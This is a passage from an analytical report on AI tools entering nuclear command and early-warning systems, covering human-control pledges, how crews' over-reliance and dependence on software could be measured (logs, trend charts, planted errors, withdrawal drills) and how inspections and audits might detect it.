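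According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against and 44 abstained. No nuclear-armed state supported it. RSIS (2026) notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

These votes are weak evidence that governments want to hand nuclear decisions to machines. The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution even though their own promise also covered the information behind a decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States feared a companion resolution on military AI would lead to a "global governance regime". Russia had objected in 2024 to terms such as "meaningful human control" because international law did not clearly define them.

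The votes do suggest that nuclear states would resist outside scrutiny of how they keep their promises. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions and no active talks on putting the principle into practice. In December 2026, 75 states that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons again called for human control of all such weapons, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). However, these states have no nuclear forces of their own.

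None of these promises requires people to keep the ability to do the job another way, and stronger verbs would not add that requirement. A crew that could not work without its software would satisfy even the 2022 wording, as long as people approved its reports.

### Changes that could pass without a decision

An order to let software launch missiles would contradict these promises and almost certainly need approval at the highest level. Many smaller changes would not look like nuclear policy. The Pentagon does not publish its approval rules for each kind of change to a warning system, so the table gives only a plausible division.

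| Change | Who would probably approve it | What they might not examine |
|---|---|---|
| Letting software order a launch | The president and senior officials | Little, because the change would be obvious |
| Buying a new warning tool | Officials responsible for requirements, budgets and testing | How crews would perform without it years later |
| Updating a filter or alert threshold | Engineers and the unit that runs the system | What crews no longer see or practise |
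| Switching from analyst approval to supervision | Perhaps only the operating organisation | Whether the job has changed although the product has not |
| Adding a chatbot to intelligence work | A separate intelligence organisation | Which nuclear staff use the resulting reports |

The Defense Innovation Unit wants alerts from the requested threat engine to support a process in which an analyst decides, one in which a person only supervises, or an automated one. An organisation could buy the software to help analysts decide and later move to supervision or automation just by changing the settings, and a rule that examined only new purchases would miss the change.

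A filter for false tracks could greatly change what staff do without changing anyone's authority. American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly seven a day. If software had resolved nine in ten of these cases beforehand, staff would have held fewer than one a day. They would have had more time, fewer distractions and perhaps more faith in the remaining alarms, but much less practice at recognising harmless events. An engineer who improved the filter could reasonably have called the change a routine update.

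An incident in spring 2026 shows how a general-purpose tool outside the warning chain could influence a dangerous decision. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the Pentagon, reports that an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts related to nuclear weapons, and that US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at a policy organisation, said that public reports suggested an analyst had used a chatbot, which was not designed for that purpose.

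The outlet is not a strong source, and analysts have made similar mistakes without AI. No nuclear force took part, so the case is not evidence that a chatbot has affected missile warning. But if the account is accurate, an office tool came close to causing a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states, and a review of the ship-boarding force's software would not have found that tool. A mistaken report like the one in this case could also influence how warning officers judge an ambiguous alert.

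Specialists don't seem to know much more about how governments would approve such tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* reports that a workshop in April 2025 showed that substantial work is needed to understand the scale of AI integration with nuclear weapons and how forces adopt and certify it. Examiners could find a bad tool during certification, before it reached a crew, but to detect dependence on a good one they would have to return after the crew had used it for some time.

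### How far integration has gone

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, said in a June interview with War on the Rocks (2026) that at the Pentagon, AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that some nuclear work was continuing, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3.

By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* describes AI integration into NC3 as "accelerating across multiple states" without a shared framework to guide it. The summary of the conversation with Vaddi and McGuire describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning.

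Part of the disagreement may be about where NC3 ends. Scharre and Depp's main examples of rapid adoption include planning and intelligence analysis, which also shape a president's options and a warning officer's view of a crisis. Nuclear programmes could therefore be a low priority even as nuclear decisions came to depend more on AI from neighbouring organisations, such as those that used it in the Iran war. Correll's word "integral" would be consistent with this, but also with a headquarters that uses AI mainly for administration. To settle this, outsiders would need a list of the tools that contribute to each step from detection to order, and the date each came into use.

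People who agree that machines should not launch nuclear weapons disagree about what AI should do before a launch. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI, including large language models, to understand how a crisis might escalate. *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that a modernised American NC3 must include AI, used in ways that strengthen resilience and ensure meaningful human control.

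Agahi sees possible benefits closer to the warning crew. Software might compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or detect that a faulty sensor had caused an alarm. A working tool of this kind might have identified the bad chip sooner in June 1980. Crews would still need a way to tell whether the sensor or the software was at fault.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, worries more about this kind of help. He fears that processing could become too fast for people to oversee the plans behind a decision, as well as the decision itself, and that a president with little time might receive strike options devised by algorithms. He also quotes Shanahan's warning that a picture AI assembles from many sources "may create false confidence". Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear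 decisions, which conflicts with at least part of Peters's proposal.

The disagreement is partly about whether people could recognise a poor analysis in time. Someone studying escalation months before a crisis can consult other experts and discard a model's answer. But if planners build a model's answer into a list of options, a president with six minutes to decide may never learn that a model contributed to the list.

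Kimball proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and banning AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. Disconnection would stop a faulty warning program from launching weapons by itself, but it would do much less to prevent dependence, because the program could still supply the only assessment the crew had time to give the president.

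## Measuring reliance and dependence: logs, planted errors and work without the tool

Commanders could measure how close a crew has come to that point, but not by watching the crew's normal work. A good warning tool is so rarely wrong that crews will send nearly identical reports whether they check every output or none.

Suppose a crew handles 2,000 alerts a year with a tool that makes one error per 1,000 alerts. The crew catches 90 per cent of the errors and never overrides a correct output, so it overrides the tool 1.8 times a year on average. If errors occur at random, the number of overrides each year follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of no overrides in a year is then e^−1.8, or 0.165, so even a crew this careful will have no overrides in about one year in six.

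A careless crew that catches only 20 per cent of the errors would have no overrides in about two years out of three. A year without overrides is therefore some evidence of carelessness, but not enough to identify a careless crew. A year with exactly one override is almost useless as evidence, because the careful crew has a 30 per cent chance of such a year and the careless crew has a 27 per cent chance.

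Five years of records would make it much easier to tell the crews apart. The careful crew has about a one in 8,000 chance of going that long without an override, and the careless crew has a one in seven chance. But staff, software and deadlines may all change in five years, and the calculation assumes that commanders know how often the tool is wrong. If engineers had cut its errors to one per 10,000 alerts, even the careful crew would have no overrides in five years out of six.

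Commanders could learn more by reviewing old alerts triggered by test flights and space launches, since the cause of such an alert usually becomes clear later. Suppose a review found that the tool had made two errors in the past year and the crew had caught neither. The chance of this is 1 per cent for the careful crew and 64 per cent for the careless one, so the errors a crew missed are much stronger evidence than the number of times it overrode the tool.

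### What logs can record

Time to concurrence is the number of seconds between the tool's output appearing and an officer approving it. The hypothetical crew described earlier needs 40 seconds to read the summary, so an officer who approves an output after 25 seconds has probably not checked it. The share of approvals that are too quick for any check is more useful than the average time, because an average can hide them. A crew that spends two minutes on half its alerts and ten seconds on the rest averages 65 seconds, which is longer than the reading time even though half its approvals were too quick.

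Quick approval of a familiar kind of launch may be sensible. Slowing down when the sources conflict or the tool shows low confidence is a better sign that officers are checking.

Analysts can also use logs to count raw-data queries per decision, the number of original sources an officer opens before approving the output. They would need this figure for each officer as well as for the crew, because a crew average of 0.5 could mean that everyone opens one source for half of the alerts, or that a quarter of the officers open two each time and the rest never open any.

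If the system also records what officers thought before they saw the tool's output, analysts can count how often they changed their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the tool's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the tool's answer. Suppose officers agree with the tool in the end on 98 of 100 alerts. This looks like harmless consensus if they agreed on 97 from the start. If they first disagreed on ten and switched to the tool's answer on eight, the agreement fraction is still 98 per cent, but the switch fraction is 80 per cent.

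### Finding a slow trend

Drift may be too slow to notice from one month to the next. Suppose crews open at least one original source for 60 per cent of alerts when a tool arrives, and chance typically moves the monthly figure up or down by 5 points (one standard deviation). If the figure then fell by one point a month, analysts who investigated only when it was more than three standard deviations below normal, or under 45 per cent, would wait 16 months.

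A cumulative-sum chart, a method that factories have used since the 1950s, adds up small shortfalls instead. Each month an analyst takes the shortfall from the original 60 per cent, subtracts an allowance for chance (here 2.5 points), and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 60 − this month's figure − 2.5)

The analyst investigates when the total passes 25.

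| Month | Alerts with a source opened | Change before the zero limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 56% | +1.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 54% | +3.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 52% | +5.5 | 18 |
| 9 | 51% | +6.5 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 50% | +7.5 | 32 |

The chart raises an alarm in month 10, six months earlier than the simple limit does, although in practice chance would shift both dates. If a crew's habits were steady and its monthly figures varied independently, these settings would produce a false alarm less than once every 50 years on average.

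The method works only if analysts keep the original target. If they reset it each year to the previous year's average, they will come to accept each decline as normal, much as NASA's engineers came to accept more and more damage to the shuttle's seals. An alarm is a reason to test the crews, not proof that they have become careless, because they might be opening fewer sources now that the tool has improved or the alerts have become easier.

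### Recording a judgement before the advice

To distinguish an officer who agreed with the tool from one who deferred to it, examiners need to know what the officer thought before seeing its advice. Researchers usually ask people to record a judgement, show them the advice, and then let them revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this order in 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed. Kahn and colleagues used it with the West Point cadets.

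When the judgement is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer puts the chance that an object is a missile at 20 per cent, the tool gives 80 per cent, and the officer then revises the estimate to 65. The weight of advice is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, because the officer moved 45 of the 60 points towards the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means that the officer adopted the tool's estimate.

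The ratio is undefined when the officer and the tool already agree, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that it can be unstable when they nearly agree. An officer who started at 79 per cent, saw advice of 80 and ended at 75 would score −4. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), which takes the measure from a 1997 paper by Harvey and Fischer, moves any value outside the range to the nearest limit.

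*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a set of experiments in which people guessed apartment prices, used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of the change. By that version, an officer who changed an estimate from 40 to 20 after the tool gave 60 would score 1, as if they had accepted the advice completely. The formula above gives −1. Examiners who wanted to compare crews would have to settle such details in advance.

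A high weight of advice isn't necessarily bad, since the advice may be good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use two measures that take account of who was right:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

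In a hypothetical exercise, the crew is wrong at first and the tool is right in 40 cases. The crew switches to the tool's answer in 30 of them, so its relative AI reliance is 0.75. In another ten cases the crew is right and the tool is wrong. The crew keeps its own answer in six, so its relative self-reliance is 0.6. A perfect crew would score 1 on both measures. A crew that always followed the tool would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a crew that always ignored it would score the reverse.

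Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online workers who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations of the advice, people kept 72 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected only 30 per cent of their wrong answers when it was right. When the system highlighted the words it had based its advice on, people corrected 39 per cent of their wrong answers, and the share of right answers they kept hardly changed. A single score for agreement with the AI would not have separated these two rates.

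These measures exclude every case in which the crew and the tool start with the same answer. This makes sense for studying influence, but the excluded cases include those in which both make the same mistake, which could be the most dangerous ones in nuclear warning.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare this with how often a perfectly rational person with the same information would follow it, and define over-reliance as following the AI more often than that. They also distinguish the harm of following the AI too often or too rarely from the harm of following it in the wrong cases.

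Suppose a crew and its tool disagree in 100 exercise cases, and exactly one of them is right each time. In the 60 cases with clear data, the tool is right 54 times. In the other 40, which have sun glare, it is right 16 times. The best policy is to follow the tool when the data are clear and the crew's own judgement when there is glare.

| Who decides | Cases in which they follow the tool | Correct decisions |
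|---|---|---|
| The tool alone | 100 | 70 |
| A perfectly rational crew | 60 | 78 |
| A crew that also follows the tool in half the glare cases | 80 | 74 |
| A crew that follows the tool in 50 clear cases and 10 with glare | 60 | 68 |

The crew with 74 correct decisions relies on the tool too much, and that accounts for all four of its avoidable mistakes. The crew with 68 follows the tool exactly as often as it should but in the wrong cases, and does worse than if it had always followed the tool. Telling this crew to rely on the tool less would not help, but teaching it how glare affects the tool might. The counts give every mistake the same weight, so examiners would need to weight a false warning and a missed attack differently. Guo and colleagues' framework allows for this, but people would still have to agree on the weights.

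In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), the question is how much of the final outcome depends on the person at all. Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a result:

Human contribution = uncertainty about the final action once the tool's output is known ÷ uncertainty about the final action beforehand

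Suppose a tool labels half of the alerts in an exercise as threats, and the crew follows its label 90 per cent of the time, whether the label is "threat" or "not a threat". An observer who hasn't seen the tool's label for an alert has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the crew will report, because both answers are equally likely. Seeing the label reduces that to 0.47 bits, so the human contribution is 47 per cent. If the crew followed the tool 99 per cent of the time, the human contribution would be 8 per cent.

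Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a theoretical weapon system whose operator made the final decision and behaved perfectly rationally. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human contribution fell below 20 per cent. Keeping a person in the loop may therefore make less difference to the outcome than governments' promises imply.

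The measure is a poor test of carelessness, however, because it counts disagreement with the tool whether or not the crew was right. A crew would score 100 per cent if it ignored its tool and chose at random, but zero if it checked an accurate tool thoroughly and found nothing wrong. A change in the score over time would be more informative. Douer and Meyer's calculation assumes that the person and the tool do not change, so they suggest repeating it at intervals when people are still learning.

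Even an officer's first judgement may not be fully independent of the tool. In a pilot for the apartment-price experiments, people guessed each price before seeing the model's answer. Those who worked with the simplest model began to make first guesses close to its answers, probably because they had learned its rules from earlier examples. To avoid this, the researchers later collected all the first guesses before introducing any model. A warning crew that has used a tool for years can no longer provide judgements from before it was exposed to the tool. If the crew's first judgements nearly always match the tool's, both may be good, or the crew may have learned to miss what the tool misses.

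This method also takes time, as it did in the alien puzzles, so a warning centre might use it only in exercises and on a random sample of routine alerts.

### Planted errors

A planted-error test introduces mistakes deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. The best-developed version comes from airports, where software occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners rarely see real bombs, so the false images give them practice and feedback as well as testing them. The idea predates airport screening; in 1964 the psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested something similar for radar operators.

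At one European airport, 728 screeners saw nearly 1.2 million of these images over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a fairly reliable measure of individual performance, if the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten on average. The results also helped predict which screeners would catch people carrying real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests. This is good evidence that planted threats can measure how people perform in real work.

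The images have to be realistic and varied. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the threats screeners are supposed to find. Screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 24 per cent had visible flaws and 26 per cent showed unrealistic situations. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images may make the system less effective. Similarly, a warning officer might learn to recognise the examiners' style in planted errors instead of learning to spot the tool's own errors.

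Airports mainly test whether people can find a threat, not whether they rely too much on software. To test a warning crew's reliance, examiners would have to make the tool's output conflict with the sensor data. The tool might label a simulated missile as a space launch in one case and report an attack that the radars have not detected in another. Examiners would also need to give the same data to comparable crews without the tool. If crews judge 95 per cent of these cases correctly without the tool and 60 per cent with it, the difference is probably due to reliance. If both groups judge 60 per cent correctly, the cases may be hard. Skitka's experiment used this kind of comparison.

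Examiners who plant errors would also have to include correct outputs and count how often crews reject them. Otherwise a crew that rejected every output would get a perfect score.

Strong claims about a crew's reliability require many planted errors. Suppose examiners want to say with 95 per cent confidence that a crew misses fewer than 5 per cent of the tool's errors. The crew must then catch so many that one with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing as well. Such a crew would catch 58 in a row with a probability of 0.95^58, or 0.051, and 59 in a row with a probability of 0.048, so the crew being tested has to catch 59 out of 59. If it misses one, it needs to catch 92 out of 93. To show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

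Even a good crew could easily fail such a test, because one that misses only 2 per cent of errors has a 30 per cent chance of catching all 59. Examiners could reach 59 errors sooner by pooling results from several crews, but a good average might then hide one bad crew.

The number of planted errors also affects the result. If examiners planted 59 errors among 2,000 alerts, errors would be about 30 times as common as usual, and crews who encountered one nearly every week would probably look harder for the next. The test would then overestimate how well they catch rare natural errors. The extra vigilance could still be useful, as it was for people in Burga's experiment who had seen the AI fail.

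Airports can plant fake threats in live screening because a false alarm there does little harm. On a live missile-warning display, a planted attack could set off alert procedures at command posts that didn't know about the test, as stray exercise data did in 1979. Officers who knew about such tests might also dismiss a real attack as a test. Examiners would therefore need a separate copy of the system, with no connection that could carry its output to anyone outside the test, and another crew to watch the live system in the meantime.

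In an exercise, the crew would know that nothing on the screen was real and might check more carefully than usual. Examiners could reduce this problem by planting a few errors in long exercises that crews do for other reasons. They could also compare logs from the exercise with logs from ordinary shifts. If officers open an average of three sources per alert in the exercise but 0.5 on ordinary shifts, their exercise score is a poor guide to how they normally work.

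Explaining a tool's reasoning may not help people notice when the tool is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A force that added explanations to its warning software would still have to test whether crews caught more errors.

### Working without the tool

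A crew could catch every planted error and still depend on the tool. To test for this dependence, examiners run a withdrawal drill, in which they take the tool away and measure the crew's speed and accuracy against a standard that commanders have set in advance.

Examiners have to measure a baseline before the tool is introduced, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a crew that later failed had lost the ability or never had it. They could give each crew 20 simulated cases and record the accuracy and time of every report. They would keep a set of similar cases for later drills, since crews would remember the originals. If no baseline was recorded, testing recruits who had learned the manual method but had not yet used the tool would be a partial substitute.

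The standard should state what the crew must report, how accurate the report must be and which sources the crew must consider. Otherwise the same drill could support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the invented crew is judged on its original four sources or the later 12.

Each drill needs two time limits, the one in force when examiners measured the baseline and the current one. A crew that meets the first limit but not the second has kept most of its skill and depends on the tool mainly because it now has less time. More practice might help a little, but commanders would also have to consider restoring the earlier limit or adding staff.

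Chance also affects whether a crew passes. Suppose the standard is a correct report on time in 95 per cent of cases, and examiners pass any crew that manages at least 18 out of 20. A crew that just meets the standard has an 8 per cent chance of failing, and one whose success rate has fallen to 80 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of passing. Examiners could reduce both kinds of mistake by using more cases or combining results from several drills.

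A drill every six months might be a reasonable starting point, although no published research on warning crews supports a particular interval. With annual drills, a loss of skill that could happen at any time would go unnoticed for six months on average. Frequent drills would also help crews keep their skills. Crews should do extra drills before and after any major change to the software, the deadline or the number of staff.

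Examiners should record the early cases separately from the later ones. A crew that takes 220 seconds over its first unaided case and 140 over its tenth can still do the work but needs time to adjust. Regular practice might solve that problem, but a real software failure could leave the crew no time to adjust. The drill should also cover upstream tools, such as the intelligence centre's sorting software in the earlier example.

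### How each method can mislead

In the table, a false positive means that a method suggests over-reliance or dependence where there is none, and a false negative means that it misses a real problem.

| Method | Possible false positive | Possible false negative | What crews may do if they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to concurrence | An officer had already studied the raw data | An officer leaves the output open while taking a call | Wait before approving |
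| Raw-data queries | Officers read a shared display that the log does not cover | Officers open sources without reading them | Open more sources for show |
| Trend chart | The tool or the mix of alerts has changed | The decline began before the records did | Distort the log behind the chart |
| Judgement before advice | An officer changes a rough first guess after a proper check | The officer has learned to think like the tool | Give vague first answers |
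| Entropy measure | A crew agrees with an accurate tool after checking it | A crew overrides the tool at random | Disagree more often to look independent |
| Planted errors | Nobody could have found the error in the data | The planted cases look artificial | Check more carefully than usual |
| Withdrawal drill | The backup equipment is faulty | The cases are too easy, or only the best crews take part | Practise beforehand |

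The methods tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement among several of them would be more convincing than a result from one. A crew that approves outputs quickly, rarely opens a source and misses planted errors is very likely relying too much on its tool. If the crew also fails a fair drill without the tool, it is probably dependent on it as well.

Crews can distort some measures more easily than others. An officer can open a file just so that the log records it, but can't fake a fast and accurate unaided report. Examiners could make the query log harder to manipulate by occasionally asking officers what a source contained. Practising for a drill is a problem mainly if the skill fades soon afterwards, which examiners could check by announcing some drills and not others.

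### What command systems have tried

Militaries have used parts of these methods, mostly after something went wrong. Fogarty's inquiry into the *Vincennes* used the ship's logs, and the Army tested Patriot crews on upgraded software. Nuclear warning crews have long trained with simulated attacks, which test whether a crew responds correctly to a warning but not whether it would notice that its software had produced a false one.

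There seems to be no public record of a nuclear warning centre that regularly plants errors in its software's output, compares its crews' performance without the tool to an earlier baseline, or uses a trend chart to look for growing reliance, though some may do so in secret. The nearest public trial of making a judgement before seeing advice is the West Point experiment, which was a short survey rather than a test in a working command system. Douer and Meyer's weapon system exists only as a calculation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices, and write that researchers have paid too little attention to how reliance develops over time.

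Military testers may also lack established methods. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices for AI that pursues goals with little step-by-step instruction. They identified people's ability to supervise such systems as a concern but did not assess it, partly because that requires experiments with human subjects, which their review did not cover. They add that testers need a defined baseline for the system's performance to judge an operator's reliance on it. Software that remembers earlier sessions may behave differently over time, so a planted-error test in January might not reliably predict how well a crew supervises the same software in June.

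Richard and colleagues give a recent example of why this matters. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but testers could do all of this without running a withdrawal drill for the commanders' staff.

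## Inspections, audits and outside scrutiny

American nuclear forces already go through many inspections, certifications and tests, but inspectors could easily miss unplanned dependence because it can arise without anyone doing anything wrong. For example, a warning crew might follow every rule and always report on time, but be unable to meet its deadlines if its summary tool failed.

### What the existing checks examine

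The best-known check is the nuclear surety inspection, "surety" being the military's word for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections* (Aftergood, 2017) describes how Air Force inspectors assess whether a unit can safely store, assemble, transport, load, lock, test and use its weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD NWTI System* (1996), an older inspection manual, has the same practical emphasis.

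Global Strike Command runs the bombers and land-based missiles, while the Space Force operates the warning satellites and radars, whose crews do not load weapons. Global Strike Command's supplement to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Staff Assistance Visit Program* does not apply to the Space Force. The Space Force presumably inspects its own warning units, but little about those inspections is public.

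If surety inspectors did visit the imaginary crew, they would compare its work with the written procedure. Once the checklist requires the tool, they would expect to see the crew using it. For staff visits, a U.S. Air Force instruction directs the visiting team to check whether headquarters' own guidance is adequate and clear. A team that took this seriously could report that crews have no guidance on what they must be able to do without the tool.

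The Personnel Reliability Program screens people with nuclear duties for problems such as drug use, poor health and erratic behaviour, so everyone in the imaginary crew could pass it.

Certification comes closer to detecting unplanned dependence, because it deals with changes. U.S. Air Force rules cover the certification of procedures, equipment, software, facilities, personnel and organisations that conduct nuclear operations. Under *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*, the command that will use a new or altered system reviews a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement to see whether the change affects its operational certification. A reviewer could ask at that point what crews must still be able to do by hand. But a crew could also lose its manual fallback if a post were cut or a deadline shortened, even with no change to the software. A warning tool may also fall outside rules written for weapon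 systems.

Strategic Command measures crews' speed, but only for the steps that follow a presidential order. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction that Hayes's institute obtained through a freedom of information request. The command wants to know how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and complete every step within the time limit. Timing starts when the message goes out, after the warning crew has finished its work.

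Even for launch crews, the method of calculation could hide a decline. Each military service may choose how to calculate its figure, for instance as a moving or cumulative average, subject to Strategic Command's approval. If crews succeeded 98 per cent of the time for nine years and 80 per cent in the tenth, a cumulative average that weighted each year equally would still be 96.2 per cent.

Hayes argues that these methods may give commanders false confidence. He quotes General John Hyten, who told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months as head of Strategic Command, but couldn't really explain why the network worked so well. Despite that record, a commander in his position would find it hard to predict what would happen if one part of the system failed.

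Congress ordered a broader check in the defence authorisation act for 2022. *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigned for the review, says that it covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. One aim was to prevent the mistaken use of a nuclear weapon after a false warning. The reviewers could therefore have asked whether crews can work unaided, but the public record does not show whether they did. They finished in 2024 and briefed Congress, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. The last comparable review, under Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, took place in the early 1990s. A similar gap would put the next one in the 2050s, and crews could lose their unaided skills long before then.

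The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is independent of the Pentagon. It examined missile warning in the 1980s, and in 2016 it drew wide attention to a nuclear command system that still used eight-inch floppy disks. Auditors can identify an old disk drive from equipment records, but they would find a lost skill in the records only if someone had tested for it. Congress could ask GAO to check whether anyone had.

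### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to a monthly test of their knowledge. Investigators discovered the cheating while looking into drug use. The Air Force suspended more than 90 officers, about half of the base's launch crew members, including some who had known about the cheating and not reported it. In March it removed nine officers from leadership posts, and the base's missile wing commander resigned.

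Launch officers needed 90 per cent to pass their tests, but many felt they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to help decide whom to promote. When the Air Force retested its launch crews, the great majority passed, so most evidently did know the material. Still, commanders could learn almost nothing from the earlier scores, since an officer whose real knowledge had slipped from 97 per cent to 91 would still have scored 100.

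In May 2008 the bomber wing at Minot faced its first defence nuclear surety inspection since its airmen mistakenly loaded nuclear warheads onto a bomber bound for Louisiana. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Meltdown*, an Air Force official said that "anything less than full compliance is unacceptable". The wing excelled in many areas and kept its certification, but it fell short in security and in moving weapons. Soon afterwards Larry Welch's Defense Science Board task force asked the Air Force to explain what its nuclear inspections were for, individually and together, the magazine reported.

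After the cheating was discovered, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, one by Pentagon officials and one led by Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey. They found that units were putting so much effort into preparing for inspections that it interfered with their main work, and that inspectors demanded perfection in minor matters. Meanwhile, maintenance crews at the three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, sending it between bases by courier. The crews' workaround is an example of what Woods described, people adapting so well to a problem that they hide it from those who could fix it.

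The reviews also led to more funding. According to The Daily Signal, Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, estimated that the improvements would require about 10 per cent more than the $15 billion to $16 billion the Pentagon was already spending. Crews may be more open with reviewers if honest answers lead to new equipment and not just lower grades.

The Air Force then changed the monthly tests to pass or fail. This removed the reward for a perfect score, but it also made a gradual decline harder to see, because 99 and 91 per cent both count as a pass. To avoid this, the service could tell officers only whether they passed, while analysts who have no say in promotions keep the exact scores and watch for a trend.

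Malmstrom is relevant because a nuclear force with frequent tests and nearly perfect results had no reliable record of what its crews could do, though the case did not involve dependence on automation.

### A dependence audit

An audit for dependence would start with what a crew has to produce and work backwards to what that requires. No government seems to have published such a procedure, so the following proposal draws on the methods and cases described so far.

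Auditors would begin by listing the tools. This would be a large task, since the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 separate NC3 systems in October 2024, spread across several services and commands. The Pentagon was also replacing many parts of the network, so auditors would have to keep the list up to date. Purchase records alone would be a poor guide, because they might not list an office chatbot at an intelligence centre as a nuclear system. Auditors could instead start with one product, such as the first report to the president, and list only the tools that contribute to it. For each tool they would record when it arrived, who uses it, and whether any document says that crews must be able to manage without it.

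They would then take a briefing from an exercise and trace every statement in it to its original source. The results for an invented briefing might look like this.

| Statement in the briefing | Source the officer has in mind | What auditors find |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detected two launches | Infrared sensors | Infrared data from which a program has removed suspected false tracks |
| Radar confirms both missiles | Ground radars | Radar data that the same program has cleaned |
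| Impact is 15 minutes away | The crew's own estimate | A software calculation that nobody has checked by hand for two years |
| There is no unusual activity elsewhere | Intelligence analysts | Ten reports that sorting software chose from several thousand |

Tracing also reveals conclusions that look independent but come from the same tool, such as the infrared and radar reports above. Suppose each type of sensor gives a certain false reading once in 1,000 occasions. If the faults are independent, both will give it together once in a million. But if the shared program puts the same false track into both reports once in 10,000 occasions, false agreement becomes about 100 times as likely, even when the crew follows the two-sensor rule. A fair comparison would also count the false alarms the program prevents, which might well outnumber those it causes.

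The next step is to check whether the people on duty could carry out the written fallback procedure. The invented crew described earlier needs 35 seconds to check each of its 12 sources by hand, and has 120 seconds to report. Three analysts checking four sources each would take 140 seconds, so the crew needs at least four analysts. Four would take 105 seconds, leaving 15 seconds to compare notes. If the night shift has only two analysts, the fallback does not work at night, however clear the manual is. If lack of practice has slowed each check to 45 seconds, the crew needs six analysts. Auditors could find this out from the roster, the training records and one timed exercise.

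Auditors should also look for the last time anyone used the fallback outside an exercise. An unplanned software outage is especially informative because nobody prepared for it. If crews sent accurate reports on time during an outage, they can probably work unaided. If they waited for engineers to restore the tool, auditors would need to know whether they couldn't do the work without it or just preferred to wait.

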